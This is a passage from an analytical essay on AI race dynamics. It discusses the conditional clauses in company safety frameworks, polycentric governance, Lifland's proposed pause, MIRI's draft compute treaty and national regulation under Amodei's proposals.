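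Amodei believes that companies also copy good practices without any agreement. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few recruits have done so, those companies take much more interest in the practice. This pressure is plausible in an industry that competes fiercely for staff, but the only evidence for it is Amodei's own experience. It should also work better for spreading practices that attract recruits than for getting companies to give up a lead.

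Some safety frameworks have let a firm relax its commitments if a competitor acts less safely. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI could adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It first had to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's October 2024 policy also allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor's recklessness was already putting the world at serious risk. In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its promise to hold back whenever its safeguards were inadequate, even if competitors did not.

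The best argument for such conditions is that a careful company achieves little by stopping if a careless one takes its place. Ostrom's villagers also made their restraint conditional, but they tolerated some cheating, whereas a single reckless developer can trigger these clauses. Suppose each of five developers has a 10 percent chance in a given year of relaxing its safeguards for reasons of its own. The chance that at least one does is 41 percent (1 − 0.9⁵). If the other four then relax theirs too, every developer's chance rises from 10 to 41 percent. The whaling convention's objection rule had the same weakness. OpenAI reduced the danger by promising to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, but it makes that judgement itself.

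### Where should a slowdown start?

People who agree that the race is dangerous disagree about who should act first. Some want to build on the many partial arrangements that already exist. Turbov's project analysed 1,041 policy documents from international bodies including the UN, NATO and the African Union. It found them converging on priorities such as accountability, data protection and security, although Turbov had expected them to split along geopolitical lines. The bodies pursue these priorities differently. On transparency, for example, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) requires that people know when AI affects a decision about them, while the Asia-Pacific group APEC relies on officials to review its use beforehand.

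Turbov argues that rules need not be identical if they protect people equally well, and that a network of institutions can survive a quarrel between two of its members. Countries can therefore begin without waiting for a treaty. This is the strongest case for polycentric governance of AI, and it is persuasive for problems such as biased decisions or medical uses, where each country benefits from its own good rules. It is weaker for the race to build the most capable models. Agreeing on priorities in documents is much easier than giving up a lead, and none of the priorities Turbov lists would limit those models.

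Lifland and his colleagues would start with an international agreement. They believe that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. If safety research needed three more years than the current pace allows and the lead were nine months, using up the whole lead would provide only a quarter of the extra time. They therefore want the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, they would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race.

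Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted such a treaty. The November 2025 version would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and require monitoring of every sizeable cluster of advanced chips. The data centre in the earlier example would reach that limit in seven hours, so occasional visits would not be enough. A treaty this strict would also have to overcome China's reported refusal of outside access and the American government's reluctance to regulate at all.

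Amodei's proposals begin with national law. He would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, impose the waiting period, and let the government block a release or even an internal training run that posed an unacceptable risk. National law is attractive because governments already have authority over the companies, so they can end the race between domestic rivals without the consent of anyone abroad. If six extra months were enough to make AI safe, a country nine months ahead could wait that long on its own. Much of the disagreement between Amodei and Lifland is therefore about how long it will take to make AI safe, which neither can measure.

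National regulation also depends on a capable regulator. Chatham House notes that the EU set aside €1 billion to enforce and implement its AI Act, while one industry estimate put the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 at $527 billion. Amodei worries that governments are slow, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he compares them to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. He writes that in four years, AI models went from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

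Others think slowing down is unwise or impossible. They argue that AI may speed up the search for treatments, so people could die because of a delay, and that if careful developers hold back, less careful ones will lead. Amodei partly agrees, calling a full pause infeasible and undesirable because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that it can be built safely. Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the White House accord as proof that the companies were already taking responsibility. The objection to slowing down is strongest against a pause by one country with a small lead. It is weaker against a verified agreement that also slows the rival, or a brief delay for safety work that a leading company thinks it needs.

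Chatham House thinks agreement is close to impossible now, because the United States can regulate at home if it wants to, China will not accept inspection, and governments cannot agree on basic facts. It thinks durable rules may come only after a crisis makes inaction worse than coordination. The break-ins of 2026 partly support this, since the accord and the incident channel followed within months. Maine's urchin fishers also got their advisory council after the catch had begun to collapse, but a serious AI accident might leave less time to recover.
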